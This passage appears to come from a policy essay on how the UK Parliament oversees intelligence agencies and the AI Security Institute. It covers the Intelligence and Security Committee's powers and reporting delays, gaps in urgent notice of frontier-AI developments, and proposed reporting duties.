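Intelligence agencies can also warn the public directly. The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share much of their intelligence. On June 22, 2026, the heads of their cybersecurity agencies published a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for and to transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. The NSA, an American intelligence agency, posted the same text, giving the public a warning about frontier AI that no law clearly required it to give Congress.

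The evidence since then supports part of the warning. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agencies were therefore right that the danger was months away, but these attacks were faster and cheaper versions of old ones, not yet the transformation the agencies had predicted.

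### The Intelligence and Security Committee

Parliament has one committee that can see secret intelligence. It dates from 1994, and its present powers come from the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. The Prime Minister nominates its members after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each House then appoints the members who come from it. Ministers cannot be members. Parliament can reject a nominee but cannot appoint anyone the Prime Minister has not nominated, whereas an American President has no say in who sits on the congressional intelligence committees.

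The nine members elect their own chair. In 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over Chris Grayling, Boris Johnson's preferred candidate.

The act lets the Intelligence and Security Committee examine MI5, which handles security at home; MI6, which spies abroad; and GCHQ. A memorandum agreed with the Prime Minister adds five more bodies, which the committee lists as Defence Intelligence, the National Cyber Force, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the National Security Secretariat and the Homeland Security Group.

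The committee can ask for classified information, but a minister may refuse on certain grounds, including national security. It can normally examine an operation only after it has ended, and only if the Prime Minister agrees that the matter is of significant national interest. The Prime Minister can also ask it to investigate, and the agencies can volunteer information. If GCHQ were intercepting messages from a foreign AI laboratory, the committee would probably have no right to examine the operation. The American committees, by contrast, should hear about a significant operation before it starts.

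Before the committee publishes a report, it negotiates with the agencies over what to remove, then sends the report to the Prime Minister. Under section 3 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the committee must leave out anything that the Prime Minister, after consulting it, considers harmful to the agencies' work, and must tell readers when it has left something out.

This check can take a long time. By convention the Prime Minister answers within ten working days, but the law sets no deadline. The Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Iran to the Prime Minister on March 27, 2025, and published it on July 10, 105 days later. Its report on Russia took nine months, a delay that would leave a report on frontier AI badly out of date. The committee sent the Russia report to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the December election, and the new Parliament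 had no committee to publish it until July 2020.

### Who oversees the institute?

The AI Security Institute is not on the Intelligence and Security Committee's list, so it almost certainly falls outside the committee's remit. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee oversees the institute's department and has examined the institute's work. Its 11 members can question ministers and publish their findings, but they have no routine access to secret intelligence.

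The Intelligence and Security Committee complained about this kind of gap well before the institute existed. In its annual reports it argued that ministers were moving national security work into ordinary departments, whose select committees could not properly examine classified material. It wanted the memorandum updated to cover the work that had moved. In 2021, when Parliament was setting up a system to screen foreign investments for security risks, the government refused to give the committee oversight of the unit responsible. Ministers said the Commons business committee could oversee it.

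That answer is fairly good for the institute's published tests, which need no clearance, but much weaker for its secret work with GCHQ. Suppose GCHQ obtained a copy of an unreleased Chinese model and asked the institute to test it. The business committee would probably never hear about the test. The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask GCHQ about it, perhaps only after the operation had ended, but would have no clear right to question the institute's testers. The Prime Minister and that committee could fix this without a new law by adding the institute's classified work to the memorandum.

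The committee has also complained about its independence, because its staff worked within the Cabinet Office, which houses two bodies the committee oversees, the National Security Secretariat and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. It also objected that prime ministers had stopped meeting it after 2014. Keir Starmer met it in July 2025, which dealt with that complaint at least for a time.

### Does Parliament have a right to urgent notice?

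Britain does not appear to have any duty comparable to the 48-hour notice on Iran or the deadlines for American whistleblower complaints. The 2013 act does not require the agencies to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and it sets no deadline for reporting a foreign advance in AI. An MP can ask the Speaker for an urgent question, which makes a minister answer in the Commons that day, but the MP has to know that something has happened. Ministers can also brief opposition leaders in confidence, much as a President briefs the Gang of Eight, though they choose when.

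Parliament can still learn of a warning quickly when a Prime Minister wants it to. On November 29, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham received a letter from the institute about companies using AI to build their next models. The institute thought it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without people. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Few American warnings have reached legislators and the public so fast. But Burnham was already due to appear before the committee that day, and nothing obliged him to mention the letter.

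At the same hearing he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It should help departments agree on a policy, but Cabinet committees meet in private and do not report to Parliament. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, also sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Britain will seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Under one of its four principles, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly.

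The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies, along with data centers and managed IT providers, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. These reports would not go to Parliament, and a dangerous new model would not trigger a report until somebody used it in an attack.

Two parliamentary committees want the government to do more. On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for an AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it. The government had two months to reply to the report's 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Burnham's announcement two weeks after that deadline did not include an AI bill. In November the business committee listed ten gaps in British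 law, including the absence of compulsory incident reports and of any legal power to obtain a model for testing.

Neither committee has made prompt notice to Parliament one of its main demands. Lawmakers could add it fairly easily, because the institute's tests provide a clearer trigger than most intelligence does. A bill could require the institute to tell both the business committee and the Intelligence and Security Committee within three days when a model completes a range that no earlier model had solved. GPT-6.2 Astra's developer would still have to hand over the model first, so the duty would work reliably only if Parliament also gave the institute the legal right of access that the business committee wants.
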